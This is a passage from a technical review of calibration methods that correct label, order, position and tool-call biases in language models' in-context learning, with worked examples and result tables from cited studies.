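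Suppose the clusters are equally wide and centred at log-odds of 0.9 and 2.5. The threshold is then halfway between them, at 1.7. A review at 1.2 is classified as negative, even though the model gave Positive a probability of 77%. The pairing step gives the clusters the wrong labels if the model, on average, rates negative reviews as more positive than positive ones.

Across nine tasks and five models, accuracy rose by an average of 13 points over no correction and 6 points over contextual calibration. With eight demonstrations, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) went from 57.0% to 88.0% accuracy on film reviews. It did not improve at deciding whether one statement follows from another because, according to Han and colleagues, its outputs for the two labels were too similar to separate.

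The method needs no extra runs if the unlabelled cases are ones the developer has to label anyway, but the fit can be unstable. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it needed more than 500 cases to become stable, although Han and colleagues got acceptable results with a handful of cases on three two-label tasks. The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with the number of labels. With 14 labels and unrestricted spreads, each cluster has 14 numbers for its centre and 105 for its spread.

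### The average of a batch of real cases

Zhou and colleagues proposed a simpler use of real cases, batch calibration. For each label, they average the log-probability over a batch of M cases and subtract the average:

offset(label) = (1/M) × sum over the batch of ln P(label | case, prompt)

corrected score = ln P(label | case, prompt) − offset(label)

With two labels, c is the mean log-odds over the batch. Estimating the bias from real cases avoids the known faults of dummy inputs, because real cases have the usual length and vocabulary, and real sentence pairs do not all match as dummy pairs do. This method needs no extra model runs, and about ten unlabelled cases were enough for good results.

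When cases arrive over time, a running average can replace the single batch:

new offset = n/(n+1) × old offset + 1/(n+1) × offset of the latest batch

The average weights all batches equally, which makes the estimate steadier but slow to change. After 99 batches, the next one counts for only 1% of the average. A developer who edits the demonstrations should therefore restart the average.

If some labelled cases are available, the developer can also adjust how much of the offset to subtract by multiplying it by a strength, γ. The developer tries values of γ from −5 to 5 and keeps the one that gives the best accuracy on the labelled cases. A γ of 0 means no correction, and a γ of 1 is ordinary batch calibration. With 128 labelled cases per label, average accuracy on PaLM 2-S rose from 74.3% to 75.3%, though it fell slightly on the three hardest inference tests.

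The main comparison covered thirteen tasks, most of which involve more than one text. Each prompt had one demonstration per label, and Zhou and colleagues averaged accuracy over five draws of demonstrations:

| Model and task | No correction | Contextual | Random in-domain words | Clusters | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 74.4% |
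| PaLM 2-S, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| PaLM 2-S, question and sentence (QNLI) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| PaLM 2-L, question and sentence (QNLI) | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 87.9% |
| PaLM 2-L, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.0% | 90.2% | 87.8% | 64.4% | 90.1% |
| PaLM 2-L, paraphrases (MRPC) | 73.2% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 70.4% |

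All the corrections helped on film reviews, which earlier studies relied on, and the choice among them hardly mattered there, but it mattered a great deal on QNLI. Batch calibration had the best average for both models, though it lowered PaLM 2-L's score by about three points on each of two paraphrase tasks. Clustering was the least reliable. Its score on BoolQ averaged 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across draws.

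Batch calibration helped much more when the prompt included demonstrations. Without any, it raised PaLM 2-S's average only from 63.0% to 64.1%, in a single run. Adding one demonstration per label improved the uncalibrated model by 3 points and the calibrated model by 10. This suggests that the demonstrations also introduced a bias, which offset much of their benefit in the uncalibrated model.

The correction also made accuracy depend less on the choice of label words. Zhou and colleagues tried ten pairs of label words, including emoji, on deciding whether a statement follows from a text. Uncorrected accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 81.2%. After correction, nine of the pairs reached at least 78%, and the tenth reached 70%.

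### When one answer is rare

Batch averaging assumes that the labels are equally likely on average. This suits a test set with equal numbers of each label, but it can make correct answers wrong when one label is rare.

A bank's fraud filter uses a model to classify ten messages, one of them fraudulent. The model gives the nine honest messages log-odds of fraud from −2.0 to −0.4 in steps of 0.2, and the fraudulent one +2.0. All ten answers are right. The mean of the batch is (−10.8 + 2.0) / 10, or −0.88. Subtracting this mean as the estimated bias raises every message's log-odds by 0.88. The honest messages at −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 move to +0.08, +0.28 and +0.48, so the filter flags them as fraud. Accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, and three of the four flagged messages are honest. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the log-odds gives −0.81 and the same three errors.

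The mean is low because most messages are honest, which has nothing to do with the prompt. A developer cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of this mix using the batch alone. If the developer knows that a tenth of messages are fraudulent, the target for the average is ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20, instead of zero. Subtracting the mean and then adding this target puts the fraudulent message at 2.0 + 0.88 − 2.20 = 0.68 and the highest honest one at −1.72, so all ten answers are right again. However, the correction is sensitive to the assumed rate. A developer who believed it was 5% would use −2.94, and the fraudulent message would score −0.06 and pass as honest.

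A less fragile correction uses only the ranking of the messages. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that such a correction only needs the model to rank positive cases above negative ones, as long as the threshold is right. In the example, any threshold between −0.4 and 2.0 works, so the developer could flag the top tenth of messages. This requires a large batch. If a tenth of all messages are fraudulent, a batch of ten contains no fraud 35% of the time, and the filter would then flag a legitimate message.

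The third option is to measure the offset on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent messages. The honest messages average −1.2 and the fraudulent one is at 2.0, so a balanced batch would average 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 leaves every answer unchanged. But someone has to find and label enough fraudulent messages first.

In published tests, base rates help when they are right. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) found extra gains on unbalanced data when an estimate of each label's share was available, but a poor estimate usually made one version of its method worse than another. Zhou and colleagues' results include a possible example of the harm from a wrong base rate. One of their test sets, CB, has 56 cases and three labels, one of which covers only about 9% of the cases. Without demonstrations, batch calibration lowered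 the number of cases PaLM 2-S answered correctly from 48 to 38. With one demonstration per label, it raised accuracy from 45.7% to 78.2%, perhaps because the bias it removed was much larger than the harm it did.

Estimating the base rate from unlabelled traffic is an older problem. Statisticians call it label shift when the share of each label changes but the cases within each label look the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common without changing its symptoms. A standard algorithm can estimate the new shares from a classifier's probabilities, but it needs good confidence calibration, which modern neural networks usually lack. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) showed that the algorithm works very well once the classifier's confidence is corrected. Removing a prompt's bias does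 not correct the confidence, so a developer would need some labelled cases here too.

Changing traffic is also a problem. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that methods for label shift typically expect a batch and do not cover a stream whose base rate keeps changing. A wave of fraud would raise the running average in batch calibration, so the filter would need stronger evidence to flag fraud just when fraud was most common.

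### Labels with several tokens

Many real labels consist of several tokens, and their length also creates a bias. The probability of a whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token can only lower it. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that a Llama 3.1 model sorting questions by topic chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

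Labels with more tokens tend to get lower probabilities. The usual remedy is to take the n-th root of the probability of a label with n tokens, which gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This overcorrects for labels with predictable endings. Once the model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the mean even if "Business" was a poor choice. Normalized contextual calibration corrects for this by dividing the mean by the same quantity for a set of content-free inputs.

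Suppose "Health" has a probability of 0.10, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.98. The product of those three is 0.044, so "Health" scores higher. The length correction takes the cube root of 0.044, which is 0.35, so "Business & Finance" now scores higher. If the content-free inputs give 0.05 for "Health" and a cube root of 0.33 for "Business & Finance", dividing each label's score by its content-free value gives 2.0 and about 1.1. "Health" scores higher again because the question made it twice as likely as it was with the content-free inputs.

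Using five demonstrations and eight datasets, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared average F1 for two models:

| Scoring method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-label probability | 54.2 | 49.7 |
| With length correction | 54.7 | 48.7 |
| Contextual calibration on the whole label | 15.4 | 14.6 |
| Length correction and calibration | 63.5 | 60.3 |

Contextual calibration without the length correction almost always chose long labels, and its F1 was 0.1 when sorting bank messages into 77 kinds. A long label has a tiny probability given the dummy input, so dividing by that probability turns small differences into huge scores. With the Llama model, the full method reached 59.5 on these messages, compared with 37.8 for the plain probability. On news topics and five-grade film reviews, it scored 5.8 and 4.1 points lower than the plain probability. Those tasks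 have only four and five labels, so the five demonstrations already showed the model all of them.

Length does not explain the collapsed labels that Guo and Yuan studied. They applied length-corrected scoring to 15 collapsed cases, and it repaired none of them.

### Changing the scale as well as the offset

A correction that only subtracts an offset cannot help a model whose log-odds are too spread out, too compressed or reversed. Gundem and colleagues therefore fit two numbers for each label except the reference label:

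corrected log-odds = w × log-odds + b

The offset b moves the threshold, and the slope w stretches the scale or, if negative, reverses it. The method fits both to labelled cases drawn from the demonstrations. With four demonstrations, it can use two as a short prompt and the other two as test cases. Using every possible pair as the prompt, in both orders, gives up to 24 log-odds with known answers. On film reviews sorted into five grades, with eight demonstrations, the method raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B from about 25% under earlier corrections to 44%, and the gain came from a negative slope.

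The twenty-four values come from only four examples, so they are not independent, and a freely chosen slope could easily overfit them. The method guards against this in two ways. It penalises corrections that give the same case different answers under different short prompts, which directly targets order sensitivity. It also limits how far w can move from 1 and b from 0. Gundem and colleagues' version of this limit rules out a negative slope when there are only two labels, so a developer has to choose between keeping the limit and being able to reverse the model's answers. The short prompts are another weakness, because a prompt with two demonstrations may have a different bias from one with four.

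Other evidence suggests that prompts affect the scale of the scores. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation* found that a slope and offset fitted on labelled cases consistently did better than its own label-free methods. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) studied LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, and added irrelevant text to the prompts instead of varying demonstrations. This text both scaled and shifted the gap between the answers' scores. Undoing both changes raised accuracy by 3.2 to 7.9 points on four test sets and reduced flips by 10.5 to 21.5 points. Values fitted on one test set also helped on the others, so the distortion came largely from the model, not the task.

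### Using a correction to find the fault

A correction can help diagnose a model's errors even if it is never deployed. If subtracting one constant restores good answers, the fault was an offset shared by all inputs. Guo and Yuan use batch calibration for this diagnosis. It restored balance in all 45 of their collapsed cases but accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the model's log-odds contained no usable information about the input, so moving the threshold replaced one constant answer with a balanced set of guesses. Their test inputs were half positive and half negative, so the problem of rare labels did not arise.

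Patel and colleagues applied the same test to their computer logs after noticing that ordinary scores did not reveal when a model favored one answer. Without demonstrations, Mistral Small flagged 98.7% to 100% of excerpts as anomalous on three of the four datasets. Its accuracy on those three was 50.0% to 50.7%, about chance level, but its F1 was 0.67 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting F1 together with the share of cases that a model flags.

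Calibration did not correct the imbalance. When Patel and colleagues scored the labels by their probabilities, 11 of 24 set-ups were one-sided with no correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. The batch result is odd because subtracting the mean always leaves some cases on each side. More than 85% of cases can end up on one side only if a few have extreme scores that pull the mean away from the rest. A single shared offset is therefore a poor description of the bias in these set-ups.

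Using the most similar past incidents as demonstrations worked much better than either correction. The models' written answers reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on two of the datasets with these demonstrations.

The direction of the imbalance also depended on the type of log. Without demonstrations, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 51.8% of all excerpts, close to the true share of one half. But it flagged 92.0% on one dataset and 11.3% on another, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was imbalanced in the same direction as Haiku on each of the four datasets. A batch that mixed the four types of log could have an average near zero, and batch calibration would then correct neither the over-flagging nor the under-flagging.

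## Searching over orders, averaging over them and training against them

Contextual calibration, batch calibration and similar corrections need the model's probability for each label, which commercial services often withhold. For example, Anthropic has an interface that lets developers send Claude models requests written for OpenAI's models. Its guide, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the settings for token probabilities as ignored, so a request for probabilities returns an answer without them and no error.

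Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that its service returns probabilities for some models under some settings. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, they have been missing from reasoning models since o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most probable tokens with reasoning switched off, but that the same request had a problem on GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. A user's post, *Get logprobs at output token level*, reports that Google's service would not return probabilities for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are individual reports about particular versions, so a developer has to test the exact model and settings. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the probabilities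 directly.

Developers can also estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this with 100 sampled answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the true probability of Positive is 0.60, 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points, or 0.2 in log-odds. Rare labels are harder to estimate, because a label with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time, which leaves its estimated log-odds undefined.

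Label probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning concludes that a review is negative, "negative" may have a 99.9% probability of being the next word. The log-odds are then −6.9, and subtracting an offset of 0.48 does not change the answer. If the demonstrations biased the answer, they did so during the reasoning. Repeated sampling still works because each sample includes new reasoning.

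Reasoning can be hard to rule out because Anthropic switches it on by default for Claude 5 models and the compatibility interface does not return the reasoning text. Requesting minimal reasoning does not always prevent it, so Wang and colleagues advise researchers to check for it by comparing the total output token count with the length of the visible answer.

### Choosing one order

A developer can instead look for an order of the demonstrations that works well. Lu and colleagues do this without any labelled cases beyond the demonstrations:

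1. Write out every order of the demonstrations, 24 for a set of four.
2. After each order, let the model continue the text with an example of its own. Discard the label, which may be wrong, and keep the 24 invented inputs as probes.
3. Classify every probe under every order.
4. Score each order by how evenly its answers are spread over the labels, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

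The score is the entropy of the answers:

score = − sum over labels of (share of answers × ln of that share)

If the model labels 12 of the 24 probes Positive under a given order, that order scores 0.69, the maximum for two labels; if it labels 23 of them Positive, the order scores 0.17. The search takes 24 generated texts and 576 classifications for each set of demonstrations. After that, each new case needs one call to the model.

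The selected orders improved results across eleven tasks by a relative 13% over the average of all orders. On film reviews, accuracy for a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion parameters rose from 74.5% to 84.8%. Choosing the best four orders with labelled cases would have given 88.9%. The largest GPT-3 model stayed at 93.9% on film reviews but gained about five points on telling opinions from facts. Lu and colleagues also scored each order by the average entropy of its individual predictions, which penalises orders that make the model overconfident. This second score improved results by 9.6% and requires label probabilities, whereas the first requires only the model's answers.

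A high score does not guarantee good answers, because a model that guesses at random also spreads its answers evenly. The score also assumes that the labels are about equally common, so on a fraud filter it would favour orders that flag far too many messages. Xu, Cohen and colleagues, in *In-context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, avoid this assumption when the developer has unlabelled cases and knows how common each label is, by choosing the order whose average predictions come closest to the known shares. Without unlabelled cases, they choose the order that gives the most even label probabilities for an empty input. This search applies the idea behind contextual calibration, and it also depends on the empty input being neutral.

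A developer with labelled cases can measure the accuracy of each order. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a development set of up to 1,000 cases. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set. In tasks where the model writes out an answer, trying 64 to 100 orders reached over 95%. Using more than about 250 labelled cases brought little further improvement.

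These percentages are less impressive than they look, because even an average order comes close to the best one. For example, if orders average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 128 would reach about 85%, and an average order would have 94% of the best order's accuracy.

The search may also need more than 250 cases. Li and colleagues averaged each order's accuracy over ten sets of demonstrations, so 250 cases gave them 2,500 answers per order, while a developer with one set would get only 250. If two orders disagree on 20% of cases, chance alone produces a difference of nearly three points in measured accuracy, which is more than the typical difference between orders. Testing 32 orders on 250 cases takes 8,000 calls for one set of demonstrations and 80,000 for ten.

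The best order is also specific to its task. Li and colleagues tested the best order for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on MATH, a set of harder ones, and tested the best order for MATH on GSM8K. In both cases, the transferred order did about as well as an average random order. Good orders do not carry over reliably between models either, so a developer has to repeat the search after changing the model or the task.

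Fixing the order stops answers from flipping only because nobody rearranges the prompt any more. Another order with the same accuracy might give different answers on a fifth of the cases, and the search gives no reason to trust one set of answers over the other.

### Averaging over several orders

Running each case under several orders and combining the answers reduces the influence of any one order. Running every order is rarely practical, because k demonstrations have k! orders, which is 40,320 for eight demonstrations. Rotation needs only k calls per case. The developer moves the first demonstration to the end, runs the prompt again and repeats this until every demonstration has been in every position once. However, most demonstrations keep the same neighbours from one run to the next.

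Averaging over a few random orders takes even less compute. If reordering the examples shifts a case's log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over four random orders has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the average over sixteen has a standard deviation of 0.2.

Suppose four orders of the same examples give a review log-odds of 0.7, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.9 for Positive over Negative. The average is −0.2, so the answer is Negative. A developer who can't see the probabilities has only a two-to-two vote, and needs more orders or a rule for breaking ties.

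Averaging over orders removes only the effects that differ between orders. If three of four demonstrations are Positive, that proportion is the same in every order, so majority label bias remains in the average. Recency bias shrinks, because each label comes last in proportion to its share of the demonstrations.

Splitting the prompt into k prompts with one demonstration each removes order altogether. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested DEmO, a method that does this and combines the resulting shifts in the label probabilities. On a test of recognising text formats, it raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 7% to 85% but left Qwen3-4B at 17%. On a test of spotting duplicates, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73% to 68%. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that separating the demonstrations helps Gemma because it has difficulty using a long sequence of them. A model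 that can learn from several demonstrations together loses more when they are separated.

### Estimating a preference for answer positions

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe to correct a bias in multiple-choice questions, where a model may favour an option because of its letter or position. PriDe reorders the options in only a few questions and uses the results to correct the rest. In their tests of the bias, moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 30B on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly did not reduce its bias.

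PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two terms, the model's preference for that letter and its belief in the option next to it:

P(letter) ∝ preference(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

With two options, the log-odds of A over B are a + x, where a is the preference for the letter A and x is the belief in the option that starts there. Swapping the options changes the log-odds to a − x, so the average of the two is a. For example, log-odds of 1.1 before the swap and −0.3 after it give a preference of 0.4 and a belief of 0.7. With more options, the developer rotates them so that each appears once at each letter, then averages the log-probabilities for each letter. This cancels the beliefs and leaves the preferences.

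With PriDe, the developer estimates the model's preferences on about 5% of the cases, averages them and divides them out of the model's predictions for the remaining cases, each of which needs only one call. For 1,000 questions with four options, this takes 1,150 calls, compared with 4,000 for rotating every question and 24,000 for running every permutation. Across 20 models, when the number of calls was kept low, PriDe reduced the bias more than the two permutation methods, and it usually raised accuracy slightly. Preferences estimated on one subject also worked on others, although accuracy sometimes fell a little when the subjects were very different.

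PriDe corrects a preference among options, but demonstrations can change that preference. Llama 30B avoided the letter C when given no demonstrations but favoured it when given five. A developer who edits the demonstrations should estimate the preferences again. The method applies only if the labels are arbitrary symbols, such as digits that stand for grades. Labels such as Positive and Negative keep their meaning wherever they appear, so there is nothing to rotate.

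### Changing the model or its input

Averaging over orders takes several model runs per query, but training can move this extra computation to a single earlier stage. One approach is to run a model under many orders, average its label probabilities, and train a second model to produce that average from any single order. Another is to show a model the same case in several arrangements and reward it for answers that are both correct and consistent. The reward must include correctness because a model that always answers Positive is perfectly consistent. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reduce the bias caused by the order of answer options. A model trained this way could still be sensitive to the order of its demonstrations, which are a different part of the prompt.

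Two changes to how a model handles attention and position could guarantee that the order of demonstrations has no effect. The model would process each demonstration without access to the others, and every demonstration would get the same position numbers. The test case could still draw on all of them, and their order would not matter because attention sums their contributions. Both changes are necessary. The diffusion models that Guo and Yuan tested can read in both directions, but they use position information and still showed order effects. Majority label bias would survive these changes, as it survives averaging. An existing model would probably need retraining, because it learned to process text in which later demonstrations can draw on earlier ones.

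Saglam and Kalogerias leave the model alone and adjust its input. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method keeps the wording of the prompt and changes the demonstrations' embeddings slightly to raise this score:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.3 × R + 0.1 × G

C is the average probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answers. R is the 10th percentile of the answer tokens' probabilities, and G measures how much the probabilities improve from one demonstration to the next. At each step, the method tries 8 or 16 small random changes to the embeddings, estimates which direction raises the score and moves the embeddings in that direction. A step takes 9 or 17 runs of the model. The slowest case took about a minute.

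On twelve tasks built around random strings, which a model cannot have memorised, average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy did not fall on any task. On the duplicates test, where the answers are True and False, Llama's accuracy rose from 69% to 76%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 60%.

Saglam and Kalogerias measured accuracy but did not test whether the method reduces flips. Majority label bias could even improve the score. If three of four demonstrations are Positive, a general shift towards Positive makes three of the demonstrated answers more probable and only one less so, although R would work against this. On the duplicates test, Qwen became more confident about True and False but hardly more accurate. The method also needs access to the embeddings, which rules out most commercial services.

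### Comparing the remedies on one test

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B, using five demonstrations per label. They measured flips mainly by reversing the label numbering. The table gives changes from the standard prompt in percentage points. The first four rows are averages over five datasets, and the rest are averages over the three datasets with more than two labels. The call counts are for five grades.

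| Method | Calls per case | Accuracy | Label-order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | 1, plus 20 to estimate preferences | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 1, plus 1 for the dummy | −2.9 | +3.3 |
| Averaging two label orders | 2 | −1.1 | not measured |
| Averaging two demonstration orders | 2 | −0.4 | not measured |
| Listwise comparison | 10 | −0.7 | −18.1 |
| Listwise insertion | 5 | −27.6 | +2.1 |
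| Pairwise, weighted sum | 50 | −8.9 | +27.8 |
| Pairwise, net wins | 50 | −0.6 | +24.5 |
| Pairwise, majority vote | 50 | −7.2 | +35.9 |
| Pairwise, mean score | 50 | −16.3 | −1.4 |
| Pairwise, Bradley–Terry | 50 | −20.5 | +43.0 |

Neither PriDe nor contextual calibration reduced the flips. The two averaging methods have no flip rate because each merges the answers that Wang and colleagues would have compared. The averaging is also crude, because the software rounds the average of two grades, so on a task with two labels every disagreement produces the same label.

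Listwise comparison gave the best balance. The prompt contains one labelled demonstration of each grade, and the model picks the one closest to the new sentence. For each numbering, Wang and colleagues repeat this with five groups of demonstrations and take a majority vote. The standard prompt's flip rate averaged 12.7% over all five datasets, so it was at most about 21% on these three, and listwise comparison therefore left a flip rate of at most about 3%. Some of this stability may come from the voting rather than the comparison, because the standard prompt gets only one vote. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of seven points.

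According to the paper's abstract, listwise comparison transfers unevenly across models and sources of bias. However, the cross-model experiment tested combinations of prompt features rather than listwise comparison, so how well the method works on models other than Qwen3-8B is unknown. Listwise insertion, in which the model places the new sentence in an unlabelled list sorted by grade, did far worse, so the wording of the task matters a great deal.

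For a developer worried about demonstration order, the pairwise methods look better than the last column suggests. They follow Qin and colleagues in having the model compare the new sentence with one demonstration at a time, pick the more positive one, and then pick again with the two swapped. The new sentence's grade is its wins minus its losses, with the range divided into five equal parts. This version lost only 0.6 points of accuracy and lowered the flips from sorting the demonstrations by 41 points for the ascending order and 33 for the descending one. The increase in label-order flips comes from asking which sentence is more negative instead, which a deployed system can avoid by always asking the same question. The main drawback is that each case takes 50 calls.

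### Why subtracting a constant leaves some flips

Subtracting one offset cannot undo flips that go in both directions. Suppose one review's log-odds change from +0.3 to −0.3 when the prompt changes, and another's change from −0.3 to +0.3. Restoring the first answer requires adding more than 0.3 to the new log-odds, and restoring the second requires subtracting more than 0.3, so no single offset can restore both. The average change is zero, so even a method that measured the offset perfectly would make no correction.

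Averaging over arrangements can help with such cases because it runs each one several times. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second choice. Rotating the options for every question also changed confident answers, and it led to the option the model had originally ranked last more often than PriDe did.

PriDe and contextual calibration may have failed in the comparison by Wang and colleagues because the effects vary from case to case, or because the offset was poorly estimated. The only dummy input for contextual calibration was "N/A", for which "neutral" is a correct answer on a scale that has a neutral grade. For PriDe, they used ten cases and two label orders, the normal one and its reverse. With five grades, "neutral" is number 3 in both orders, while number 1 stands only for the two extremes.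 Averaging over the two orders therefore doesn't cancel the effect of the sentences' content, and the estimated preference for 3 partly reflects how many of the ten sentences were neutral. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the flips went mostly in one direction, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The comparison also provides no evidence on majority label bias, because its demonstrations are balanced. Three Positive demonstrations and one Negative might well shift the model's predictions for most reviews in the same direction by similar amounts, and subtracting an offset can remove that kind of bias. Testing this would require prompts with unequal numbers of each label and a count of how often the model gives each answer before and after the correction.

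## Whether to call a tool, and which one

For each request, an assistant that can search the web or run code has to decide whether to call a tool and, if so, which one. Both choices depend heavily on parts of the prompt other than the request, but researchers have hardly tested the effect of examples in the prompt. Only three of the studies below vary the examples of tool use, and none measures how often the model calls a tool.

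### The call as a first token

Some models open every tool call with a special token that has no other use. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used this to study Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. If the call token is the most probable first token of the reply, the model calls a tool. Otherwise it answers in text. The choice then works like the choice of a label, with these log-odds:

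log-odds of a call = ln( P(call token) / (1 − P(call token)) )

A single word in the request can decide whether a model calls a tool. The model tended to call a tool when asked to "write" a function and to answer in text when asked to "discuss" it. Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the verb. They kept only pairs in which the choice flipped, so the pairs don't show how often one word has this effect, but they helped the researchers locate the choice inside the model. The researchers measured internal activity about two thirds of the way through the network and took the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it call a tool on every new "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped the call on every new "write" prompt. In long customer-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding the difference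 produced calls on 70% of the turns where the model had replied in text, and subtracting it removed 37% of the calls.

The rest of the prompt creates a strong lean before the request has any influence. It has three parts: a role instruction, a list of tools with their descriptions, and a template for writing a call. Gong and colleagues removed parts and measured the average probability of a call on 200 coding tasks:

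| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Without the template | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Without the tool list | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

With the template alone, the model was almost certain to call a tool, even though the prompt listed none. Such templates usually contain a sample call with placeholder names, so they are a little like a demonstration that has an answer but no request. The tendency to call a tool may therefore be related to majority label bias, though Gong and colleagues did not test this.

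The tool list changes how much the wording of the request matters, so the prompt contributes more than an offset here. On the averages in the table, asking for analysis lowers the log-odds of a call by 7.3 with the full prompt but by only 3.4 without the tool list. Unrelated text of the same length had an intermediate effect, so part of the tool list's effect comes from its length.

The first token of a reply is a less reliable sign of whether a model will call a tool when the model writes text before the call. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* that some calls come in the middle of a reply. They therefore used the probability of the call token only to rank requests, and measured call rates by counting actual calls.

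### A lean towards calling

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, used the When2Call benchmark to measure models' bias towards calling tools. Some requests in the benchmark need a tool, and others lack information that the tool would require. For example, if a user asks for music on Spotify without naming a song or a device, the assistant should ask for both. Six open models with one to nine billion parameters called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that needed one, but responded correctly in only 2% to 42% of the cases where they should not have called one.

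To find out why, Shi and colleagues split each model's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose. Some features were more active before calls, and others before questions to the user. The margin m is the average activity of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted this formula to the models' own choices:

log-odds of a call = β × m + β₀

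β₀ was positive in all six models, so each was more likely than not to call a tool when m was zero. If the choice depended only on the balance between the two groups, β₀ would be zero, and calling and not calling would be equally likely at m = 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, β is 4.0 and the probability of a call at m = 0 is 89.4%, so β₀ is ln(0.894 / 0.106), or 2.13. The two choices become equally likely for this model only when m falls to −2.13 / 4.0, or −0.53.

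The same numbers give the correction. Adding δ = −β₀/β to every margin cancels the offset, because β(m + δ) + β₀ = βm. Shi and colleagues approximated this shift by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it wrote its reply. The table shows how often each model was right before and after:

| Model | A call was right | No call was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
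| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% | 69.3% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% | 55.2% → 53.6% |

The correction helped four models, but even the best got almost half of the no-call cases wrong. Either the shift did not fully cancel the offset, or the model's internal evidence often favored a call when it should not have. The second explanation fits the Gemma models, whose features barely distinguished right calls from wrong ones.

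The correction did less harm than an instruction. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence telling Ministral-3-8B to ask for missing details before acting, its accuracy rose by 45 points on cases where it should not call a tool but fell by 56 points where it should. The correction also removed some valid calls. In the five models other than Gemma-3-1B, 255 of the 262 valid calls it removed came from the half with the lower margins, as one would expect from moving a threshold.

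The size of the offset is less certain than its direction, because it depends on what counts as balanced evidence. A margin of zero (m = 0) means the two groups of features are equally active on average, but the evidence may still be unequal. When Shi and colleagues retrained the sparse autoencoder with different settings, the sign of the offset stayed the same in 34 of 36 cases. But for Ministral-3-8B, the probability of a call at m = 0 ranged from 43% to 91%. The formula covers only the choice between calling a tool and asking the user for information, since the researchers left out direct answers and replies that the task was impossible.

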